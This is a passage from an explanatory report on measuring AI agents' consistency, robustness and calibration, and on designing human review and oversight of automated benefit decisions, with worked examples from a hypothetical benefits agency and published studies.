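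Rerunning tasks can't replace testing more of them. If testers run the erratic system five times on each of 40 tasks, they get 200 independent results, and the 95% margin of error on its average success rate is about 5.5 percentage points. Every rerun of the steady system repeats the first result, so testers get only 40 independent results and a margin of about 12 points. Testing many refusals under a few benefit rules has the same problem.

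Repeated runs also help the agency compare two versions of a system. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then uses McNemar's test, a standard method based only on the tasks whose status changed. Suppose an update makes nine test claims consistently right, but three others no longer consistently right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Someone should also review the three claims that got worse, because an overall gain doesn't help people with similar claims.

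### Why identical inputs give different results

Rabanser and colleagues set their language models' temperature to zero wherever they could, but results still varied between runs. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next word. At zero, the model should always choose the highest-scoring word, so the same input should produce the same output every time.

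Rounding is one reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up a huge number of terms, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that word, so the answers can end up very different.

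Results can also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Some models that reason at length before answering don't let users set the temperature, and Rabanser and colleagues left those on their default settings. An agent that searches the web may find a different page on its next visit.

A supplier that offers "temperature zero" as proof of consistency is promising too much, because rerunning a claim at that setting may still produce a different decision. The agency should therefore store the output and the records the system used for each claim, in case the decision is appealed. It should also test with the settings it will use in practice. Rabanser and colleagues note that some agents need a higher temperature for the best accuracy. Testing those agents at zero could overstate their consistency.

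### Different steps and different costs

Two runs can reach the same recommendation in different ways. If the system checks the wage-record database in only four runs out of five, some claimants get a decision based on less evidence than others. Measuring outcome consistency won't reveal this if the recommendation happens to be right each time.

Rabanser and colleagues use two measures for an agent's steps. One compares the mix of actions in each pair of runs, using a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). The other compares their order by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other:

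order consistency = 1 − edits needed / length of the longer sequence

Suppose that in one run the system reads the claim, opens the payslip, checks the wage record, calculates the award and makes a recommendation. In another run, it checks the wage record before opening the payslip. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so consistency on that measure is 1. Changing one order into the other takes two substitutions in a sequence of five, so order consistency is 0.6. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, the team compares only successful runs here because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

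A low score isn't necessarily bad. Nobody is harmed if the system opens the payslip second instead of third, and an agent that can change its sequence of steps may cope better when a database is down. The agency could list the compulsory checks and count how often the system completes all of them, which would be more useful than a general score.

To measure the consistency of costs, the team divides the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or the number of calls to the model, by its mean. It averages these ratios and puts the result into an exponential, so that identical runs score 1:

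resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

If four runs cost 10p each and a fifth costs 60p, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20p, and the score for cost is exp(−1), or 0.37. This variation can affect claimants. If an agency limits the time for each run to control its costs, the system may abandon the claims that take longest, which could well be the complicated ones.

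### Robustness as a ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / baseline accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

Testers calculate robustness separately for rephrased instructions, altered interfaces (such as renamed fields or a new date format) and tool faults. If a benefits system gets 95 of 100 test claims right, but only 76 after testers reword the claimants' letters, its robustness to rewording is 0.80 (76 ÷ 95).

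This ratio is simple and easy to compare, but it doesn't show how accurate a system is. A system that falls from 90% to 81% has the same robustness, 0.90, as one that falls from 30% to 27%. The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording a letter makes ten right recommendations wrong and ten wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same and robustness is 1, even though the result changed for 20 people. As with the medical models, testers need to count the answers that changed as well as those that were right.

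Testers should also run the original and reworded claims several times each, because an erratic system will give different results on the two even if the wording makes no difference to it. The score can't exceed 1, so chance gains don't offset chance losses, and such a system will tend to score slightly below 1.

### Worst cases, worst-off groups and guarantees

An average over many changed conditions can hide a serious problem under one of them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) adds three measures to the average: the worst result, the average of the worst fifth of results, and the share of runs that reach a chosen threshold.

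Suppose testers reword the letters in ten ways. The system's baseline is 95%, and across the ten versions it gets 96%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 94%, 94%, 93%, 92%, 80% and 60% of claims right.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89.4% |
| Robustness ratio from the average | 0.94 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 70% |
| Worst result | 60% |
| Share of rewordings with at least 90% accuracy | 8 in 10 |

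The ratio of 0.94 would reassure most managers, but the last two rewordings may represent how some claimants always write. The "worst result", though, is only the worst one testers found. If one in 50 letter styles confuses the system, a test of ten randomly chosen styles has only an 18% chance of including one that does. A supplier can improve its reported worst result by testing fewer conditions, so any such figure should come with the number of conditions tested.

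Measuring the worst-off group is often more practical, because the agency knows who its claimants are. Suppose rewording lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 93%, a ratio of 0.98. Accuracy for the tenth of claimants who write in a second language could have fallen from 95% to 75%, a ratio of 0.79, with no loss for anyone else. Small samples cause difficulties here too. If testers divide claims into ten groups of 20 and the true accuracy is 95% in every group, there is a 54% chance that at least one group scores 85% or lower. A bad result in a small group is a reason to test more claims from that group before drawing conclusions.

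Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee instead of a list of tests. It proves that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer to a particular input. This is easy for a simple score that multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. The answer changes only when the score crosses a threshold, and the smallest change that could make this happen has the size

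distance of the score from the threshold / length of the list of weights

If the weights are 3 and 4, their length is √(3² + 4²), or 5. If a claim scores 10 points from the threshold, any change to its inputs with a combined size below 10/5, or 2, will leave the decision the same. Large neural networks need more complex methods. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, there is a mathematical guarantee, with high confidence, that small changes to the input won't alter it.

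The guarantee covers every change of that size, including changes no tester thought of. Its weakness is that size is hard to define, since two photographs that differ slightly in brightness are numerically close, but two letters with the same meaning may share hardly any words. A certificate also doesn't show that the protected answer is right. Certification could be useful for a system that reads medical scans, but for a benefits system, testing by group and by type of document is likely to find more of the important problems.

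Whichever of these measures the agency uses, it should report the results separately from ordinary performance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, advises against averaging the two. The average would depend mostly on how many difficult cases testers included, and adding easy ones would improve it.

### What a study of 15 models found

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues, is one of the most detailed attempts to apply these measures. Its current version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates customers who want to change or cancel airline bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the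 other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tested agents with rephrased instructions, with altered interfaces, and with a 20% chance of a fault each time they used a tool. The team used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the records of each run for broken rules. The tracker gives the following scores, where 1 is always best.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
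|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to rephrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to altered interfaces | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks with no rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

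With five runs per task, a consistency score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task disagreed about 8% of the time, and a score of 0.55 means that they disagreed about 28% of the time. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored higher on outcome consistency (0.80) than ten of the other 14 agents because it failed so regularly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

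Rephrasing lowered agents' success more than tool failures did. Agents lost between 4% and 24% of their baseline success under rephrasing, while eight of the 15 lost nothing when tools failed. The losses from rephrasing were larger on GAIA, where an agent that slightly misreads a question can start an entirely different web search, than on τ-bench, where agents have few possible actions and so a misreading does less damage.

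The design of the tests could explain both results. GPT-4o wrote the rephrased instructions, including their typing errors and abbreviations. The automatic checks the paper describes removed only formatting errors and very short texts, so some versions may have lost information that the agent needed.

The fault test may also have been milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the paper's outline of the code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts would fail only 10.5% of the time. If the code works as printed, agents saw an error on about 2% of calls. An agency whose wage-record database is down for a whole afternoon shouldn't assume that its system would cope as well as the agents in the test.

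The rules in the customer service tests included checking a customer's identity and not cancelling a booking without permission. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The latest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the quality of agents' confidence estimates into one reliability score. They report safety separately because serious rule violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their safety measure combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are, as in the risk formula for wrongful refusals.

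Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three parts. It breaks no rules in 99 tasks out of 100 but does the most serious kind of harm in the remaining one, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Adding safety as a fourth equal part would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers instead treat safety as a requirement that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

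This is sensible, but it makes the overall ranking easy to misread. The second-place agent broke a rule in 6% of tasks and the third-place agent in only 1%, so a buyer who compared the two only on their reliability scores would choose the one that breaks rules more often.

A combined score can also hide weak results even in the parts it includes, because a high score for handling tool faults can make up for a low one for consistency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this by keeping every measure separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts.

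### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over about two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The comparison is not straightforward because the two scores cover different ranges. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80% across the agents, but the reliability score never fell below 0.69, even for an agent that failed five tasks out of six, so it had much less room to rise. In the tracker's figures, more accurate agents also nearly always had higher reliability scores, with a correlation of about 0.92. Much of this correlation comes from the part of the reliability score that concerns confidence. For outcome consistency alone, the correlation with accuracy is only about 0.43.

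Outcome consistency is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. If average accuracy is *a*, outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)², can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but the minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so further gains in accuracy will eventually force consistency up. The agents fit this pattern fairly well. The least consistent had 50.3% accuracy, and the four most accurate all scored above 0.80.

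*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a closer link between accuracy and consistency. The researchers gave agents 39 tasks that required reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and data. They ran five agents five more times each, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent. However, five agents is a small sample, and average success was 93%. At that success rate, consistency cannot fall below 0.74, so the result is weak evidence about agents that fail more often.

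The same study shows why it matters that Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% with either of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences may be variation between runs. Still, it would be risky to treat any of these scores as a property of the model alone, and an agency should test the complete system it intends to use.

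PREreview, a site for reviews of research papers, has published a favourable review of the earlier version, which covered 14 models. The reviewer accepts that reliability lags behind accuracy, but questions the equal weights in the overall score and asks whether some measures overlap. The reviewer also objects to using one AI system to judge how much harm another has done, when nobody has established how reliable the judge is. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends comparing such judges with human reviewers where possible. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan more human checking. The problem weakens the safety results more than the consistency results, because both benchmarks have fixed right answers.

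In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also list reasons to doubt their own findings. One is that reliability may be improving slowly compared with accuracy but not slowly in absolute terms. If the trend continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That is a reasonable guess based on experience in other kinds of engineering, but the study has no data on agents that reliable.

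Agents that succeed more often can remain noticeably inconsistent and sensitive to wording, so accuracy is not enough to judge them by. The headline claim that reliability is improving slowly in general is much less clear, because it depends on how the researchers built the score and on two benchmarks, one of which has 26 tasks. Neither benchmark involves decisions about benefits, credit or medical treatment.

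### How the required success rate changes the verdict

Rabanser and colleagues think unpredictable failures would stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work only if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. How far away that seems depends heavily on which success rate is measured.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks.

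In METR's method, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length increases. For a model with horizons of 60 and 15 minutes, this gives a simple formula:

odds of success = 60 / length of the task in minutes

The odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%, for a 15-minute task and 4 to 3, or 57%, for a 45-minute task. The model can therefore do 45-minute tasks if the requirement is to succeed more often than not, but not if it is to succeed 80% of the time. For 99% success, the formula gives a length of 36 seconds, and for 99.9%, less than four seconds. The last two figures are extrapolations and shouldn't be taken literally, since a few badly marked tasks could change them completely. But they show how a model that seems able to do an hour's work can be unsuitable for work that allows one mistake in 1,000.

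An 80% horizon also doesn't show whether failures are steady or erratic. The model might solve the same four out of five 15-minute tasks every time, or it might solve each of the five on four attempts out of five. METR's curve would look the same in both cases, but a benefits agency would need to respond to them differently.

The agency could learn more by running each of the 40 unaltered claims in its test plan five times and requiring every recommendation to be right. This would easily expose a system that is generally erratic. If each run had a one in 20 chance of error, 200 runs without a mistake would be almost impossible. The test is much weaker at detecting a system that is erratic on only one claim. If the system always gets 39 claims right but has a one in 20 chance of getting the other wrong on each run, the test has a 77% chance of missing the problem.

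## Choosing which cases go to a person

Testing won't eliminate the benefits agency's 200 wrongful refusals, and its caseworkers can't re-examine all 10,000 recommended refusals a year. The usual answer is to give each recommendation a confidence score. Those that score above a threshold take effect automatically, and the rest go to a person. This helps only if wrong recommendations tend to get low scores.

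Many statistical models calculate a probability with each prediction, which can serve as the score. Companies that use a language model through a supplier often can't see its internal probabilities, so Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues had a model judge eight times whether a chatbot's reply was safe, and used the share of "safe" votes as the score.

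### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, testers put answers with similar confidence into groups and compare the two figures in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

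Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies, applied here to confidence. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Scores that carry no information give an AUROC of 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two properties. If *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

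Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better for the Brier score and the calibration error, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract both from 1 so that higher is better.

Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives 80 answers 95% confidence, and 76 of them are right. It gives the other 20 answers 20% confidence, and four of them are right. The third gives every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong answer 50%.

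| | Same score for all | Informative scores | Miscalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.178 |
| Wrong answers among the 20 least confident | 4 (chosen at random) | 16 | 20 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same score, so using its scores to choose 20 answers for review is no better than picking at random. The third is badly calibrated and has the worst Brier score, but its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer with time for 20 answers would see every mistake. Testers can also correct its scores easily, by using past results to work out how often answers scored at 60% and 50% are right. The same correction wouldn't help the first system, because every answer would still have the same score. Discrimination is therefore more important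 than calibration for referral.

The benefits agency could easily miss this problem. About 98% of its system's refusals are right, so a system that attached 98% confidence to every refusal would have no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.02. Both figures look excellent, but the confidence scores would be useless for finding the 200 mistakes because they would all be the same.

### How well agents' confidence predicts their errors

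Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, or how well a model estimates how often it will succeed overall, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well a model identifies the tasks it will fail, generally improved on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, but not on GAIA, which involves web research and files. Some of the newest models were worse at discrimination on GAIA than their predecessors.

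The agents' confidence scores were more useful on GAIA than on τ-bench, even though discrimination had been improving on τ-bench. The researchers also checked whether accuracy rose when they set aside each agent's least confident answers. On GAIA, it rose modestly for most agents. On τ-bench, most agents did no better than if answers had been set aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so small differences between agents there could easily be due to chance.

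The overall reliability score in that study uses only the Brier score for this part. As the three systems above show, the Brier score can favour a system whose confidence is useless for choosing which cases to refer. A buyer who plans to refer cases should ask for the AUROC separately, measured on cases like their own.

### What the agency gains from 2,000 reviews

Suppose the agency's caseworkers can review 2,000 of the 10,000 refusals, and the 2,000 with the lowest confidence contain 120 of the 200 errors. If the caseworkers catch half of those, they correct 60. They miss the other 60 and never see the remaining 80, so 140 wrongful refusals stand. A random 2,000 would contain about 40 errors, and if the caseworkers caught half of those, about 180 would stand.

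The next table adds invented figures for other amounts of review.

| Refusals reviewed | Errors among them | Error rate among the rest | Errors that stand if caseworkers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1.3% | 160 |
| 2,000 | 120 | 1.0% | 140 |
| 5,000 | 170 | 0.6% | 115 |
| 10,000 | 200 | None left | 100 |

Automating fewer refusals lowers the error rate among those that remain automatic, but each extra review achieves less. The first 1,000 reviews correct 40 errors, while going from 2,000 to 5,000 takes three times as many reviews and corrects only 25 more. The number that stand is

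errors × (1 − share referred × share caught)

or 200 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 140. Because the two shares multiply, raising the share referred from 60% to 90% would help exactly as much as raising the share caught from 50% to 75%. Either would leave 110. An agency that buys a better confidence score while its caseworkers approve whatever they see may get very little for its money.

The result is also far from the limit the agency considered earlier, one wrongful refusal in 1,000, or about ten a year.

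### Setting the threshold when reviewers are few

The simplest method is to set the threshold so that 2,000 refusals a year go to caseworkers. This stays within the budget but doesn't limit the errors in the other 8,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes first setting limits on both error and review work, then looking for a threshold that meets them. Testers choose the threshold using one set of cases and check it on another set they haven't used. If no threshold meets every limit, the system doesn't qualify to act alone, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

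The agency can't keep to its limit of 2,000 reviews and also hold the error rate among automatic refusals to 0.5% or less, since even 5,000 reviews leave a rate of 0.6%. It would have to hire more caseworkers, improve the system or stop refusing people automatically, and it is better to learn this before release.

Copying a round threshold such as 90% can waste a lot of reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a small test of a system that classifies surface defects in industrial products, reports that a fixed threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of 270 cases to people, including both of the system's errors. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors with only 14 referrals, because the system was right in all 223 cases between 0.60 and 0.90. Choosing 0.60 on that basis would still require a test on new cases. The 33 cases decided automatically at the 0.90 threshold contained no errors,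 but by the rule of three, that rules out only error rates above about 9%.

Even a sensible threshold can require a large staff. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model to extract nine facts, such as whether alcohol was involved, from police reports of road crashes. If 90% of the positive findings had to be right, Texas would need 68,049 review decisions a year, 20,262 of them about alcohol. A finding counted as right if it matched the existing coded records. The system needed less review when it was measured against human readers instead, so the total is probably too high.

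Reviewers also have a daily limit, which annual totals don't show. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's work over a month differs from balancing it every day. The agency's 2,000 reviews a year come to eight each working day. If 30 low-confidence refusals arrive on Monday, 22 claimants must wait or go without a review.

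### Four referral rules

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and audit. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds, which accepts cases with high scores, rejects those with low scores and refers those in between to a person. The agency could set the two thresholds so that refusing somebody automatically requires much more confidence than paying them.

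The weakness of a threshold is that it ignores whether a person would do any better. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that when people can take only a limited share of cases, the best rule refers a case if

expected system error − expected human error > *t*

where *t* depends on how many cases people can take. Suppose the system gets 20% of claims with unreadable payslips wrong, but caseworkers get 18% of them wrong too. On couriers' claims, the system errs 10% of the time and caseworkers 2%. A confidence threshold would send the unreadable payslips first, and 100 reviews would prevent about two errors. Spending the same 100 reviews on couriers would prevent about eight.

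A learned referral rule tries to estimate this difference for each case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found that referring images by the model's uncertainty alone beat both full automation and leaving everything to people, and that predicting both the model's errors and people's errors did better still. To train such a rule, the agency would need many claims that each have a known right answer and an independent decision by a caseworker, which few agencies have. The estimates also go out of date when staff change. Caseworkers' accuracy can even vary within a day, so the referral rule in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) factors in how much work people have already done.

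Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on the error rate rather than estimating the rate. It uses past cases to work out which answers the system can rule out in a new case, and refers the case to a person if more than one answer remains. For example, the agency could take 999 past claims from people who qualified and record the system's confidence score for "pay" on each. Suppose the tenth-lowest score is 8%. The agency then lets the system refuse a claim automatically only when its score for "pay" is below 8%. If the next qualifying claimant comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest ten is 10 in 1,000, so the risk of an automatic wrongful refusal is at most 1%.

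This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. But 1% of the 89,400 people who qualify is 894, more than four times the number the system wrongly refuses now. A guarantee of one in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 past claims from people who qualified. The method also doesn't limit the number of referrals, so a system that is poor at distinguishing people who qualify from those who don't might send caseworkers nearly every claim.

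Referral by stakes sends certain decisions to a person however confident the system is. Pan and colleagues recommend listing the actions that need human confirmation and enforcing the list through permissions that an AI agent can't override. The agency might refer every refusal that would remove a claimant's only income.

This uses up review capacity. Suppose there are 1,500 such refusals, containing 30 errors, including all ten that would cost somebody forty weeks of income. The remaining 500 reviews go to the least confident of the other refusals and cover 50 more errors. Caseworkers who catch half would correct 40 errors instead of 60. If the ten worst errors are no more likely than others to get low confidence, caseworkers would save 340 weeks of income instead of 348, and help five of the ten worst-hit people instead of three. The agency would have to decide whether sparing two more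 people a forty-week loss justifies letting 22 more people lose four weeks. The stakes rule seems preferable here because it is hard to recover from about nine months without income, though a longer list of protected decisions could easily change that.

### Errors the system is confident about

In the agency's example, 80 of the 200 errors are confident refusals, which no caseworker sees. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests AI systems that grade other systems' answers, reports errors made with at least 90% confidence as a share of all errors. This figure is useful to request from a supplier if it comes with the share of all answers that reach 90% confidence, because a system that is rarely confident will make few confident errors but leave little to automate.

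These errors may well share a cause, such as an outdated benefit rule, that makes the system refuse a whole group of people with high confidence. Reviewing more low-confidence claims won't reveal the mistake.

Random checks of confident cases can. Gibbs and colleagues build them into a referral rule with a moving threshold. The system refers everything below the threshold and a small random share of everything above it. If a random check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because that error probably represents many unseen ones. If a reviewer finds an error below the threshold, it falls slightly. The rule keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, whatever the quality of the scores, to within

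(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*

where *η* controls how fast the threshold moves, *γ* is the share of confident cases checked and *n* is the expected number of errors.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With *η* and *γ* both at 0.05, the agency's 200 errors a year give a margin of 20 percentage points, so the actual rate could be 40% when the target is 20%. With 2,000 errors, the margin would be two points. In the researchers' two tests on chatbot safety, at least a fifth of the judged replies were unsafe, and the rule worked fairly well, although two of the three versions slightly exceeded the target in one test. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer is always right, which isn't true of caseworkers who catch half the errors.

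### When conditions change

A threshold depends on the cases used to set it. Suppose a large employer redesigns its payslips, and the system misreads them in 60 refusals while its confidence stays at 98%. All 60 refusals would go out automatically. Checking 5% of confident refusals would include about three of these, and the caseworkers might recognise one or two as wrong.

An agent's calibration can depend heavily on the task. Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents in their study as severely overconfident on τ-bench, but the same agents were noticeably better calibrated on GAIA. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't directly measure distribution shift. It is still a good reason not to rely on a calibration figure from somebody else's cases.

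After a shift, people must check enough of the new cases before the scores can be recalibrated. Until then, it is safer to refer all claims with the new layout to a person, whatever their score, though this immediately adds to the caseworkers' queue.

### When referrals arrive all at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo runs driverless taxis there and designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the reply. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

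According to a later filing to California's transport regulator (Waymo, 2026), some signals went dark as early as noon, and the cars coped without notable problems for several hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

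SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though this probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo says only 829 of its vehicles operated in the area. The authority also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. So although most cars eventually moved, waiting for a person was not safe for everyone around them.

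The safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports him, because asking for help at a dark junction is reasonable for one car but not for hundreds that depend on the same small group of people. Waymo has not said how many remote workers were on duty that evening, but in February 2026 it gave a figure of about 70 worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

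Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert is an obvious improvement. Sending fewer requests shortens the queue but also reduces human checking when conditions are most unusual, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark traffic signals well enough on their own.

The benefits agency could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose caseworkers can review eight refusals a day and normally receive six. If a new payslip design adds 200 referrals in one week, clearing them will take 100 working days, because caseworkers have time for only two extra cases a day. If the agency had set its threshold so that caseworkers normally received eight cases a day, the backlog would never clear.

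Leaving some capacity unused and grouping referrals by cause would help. One experienced caseworker could work out how to read the new payslip, and engineers could correct the system, test it and rerun the 200 claims. If the wage-record database goes down, the agency should hold the affected claims and rerun them when the database is back, because caseworkers can't check the income without it either. New applicants with no income should go to the front of the queue.

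## What an overseer needs, and how organisations fail to provide it

Sending the right claims to a caseworker helps claimants only if the caseworker can find and correct mistakes. The benefits agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed a claim even if the caseworker couldn't see the original payslip, had ten minutes for a file that needed an hour, or needed a manager's signature to turn a refusal into a payment.

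### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
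- Self-control: they can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

Causal power excludes what the researchers call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A form for challenging refusals would also be a pseudo-option if managers never read it. The definition still counts options that are real but unattractive, which seems generous, because an overseer who expects trouble for using an option may never use it.

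This scheme does not treat competence and time as separate conditions, but both affect whether an overseer meets the conditions it does list. A competent overseer is more likely to meet them, while someone with only a few seconds may not understand the case or may be unable to act before the decision takes effect. It is more practical for an agency to check five things: power, information, competence, time (including working conditions that let people concentrate) and motive. Each has a different remedy, but an overseer needs all five at once. If each were adequate in 90% of reviews, independently of the others, all five would be adequate in only 59% of reviews.

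*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides an overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, overseers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a feasible intervention. These distinctions help to locate a fault. For example, a benefits agency would need to fix data access if a claimant's wage record is missing from the caseworker's screen, redesign the screen if the record is hidden under the fourth tab, and provide training or a clearer label if the caseworker mistakes pre-tax wages for after-tax wages.

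The researchers also turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

### What Article 14 covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists five abilities that overseers should have, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues matched the list to their own conditions, using the text the European Parliament approved in 2024. The table adapts their comparison to the five needs.

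| What the overseer needs | Ability in Article 14(4) | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power | (d) disregard, override or reverse an output; (e) stop the system safely | Whether managers discourage overrides |
| Information | (a) understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it; (c) interpret its output | Whether the overseer sees what went into the system |
| Competence | Assumed by (a) and (c) | How much knowledge of the subject is enough |
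| Time and attention | (b) remain aware of automation bias | How many cases one person may handle |
| Motive | No direct equivalent | Whether the overseer gains from approving |

An overseer needs to see a system's inputs as well as its output. At a benefits agency, for example, a caseworker who reads "refuse, no evidence of income" can understand that output perfectly and still approve a wrongful refusal if the evidence is in a badly scanned payslip that only the system received.

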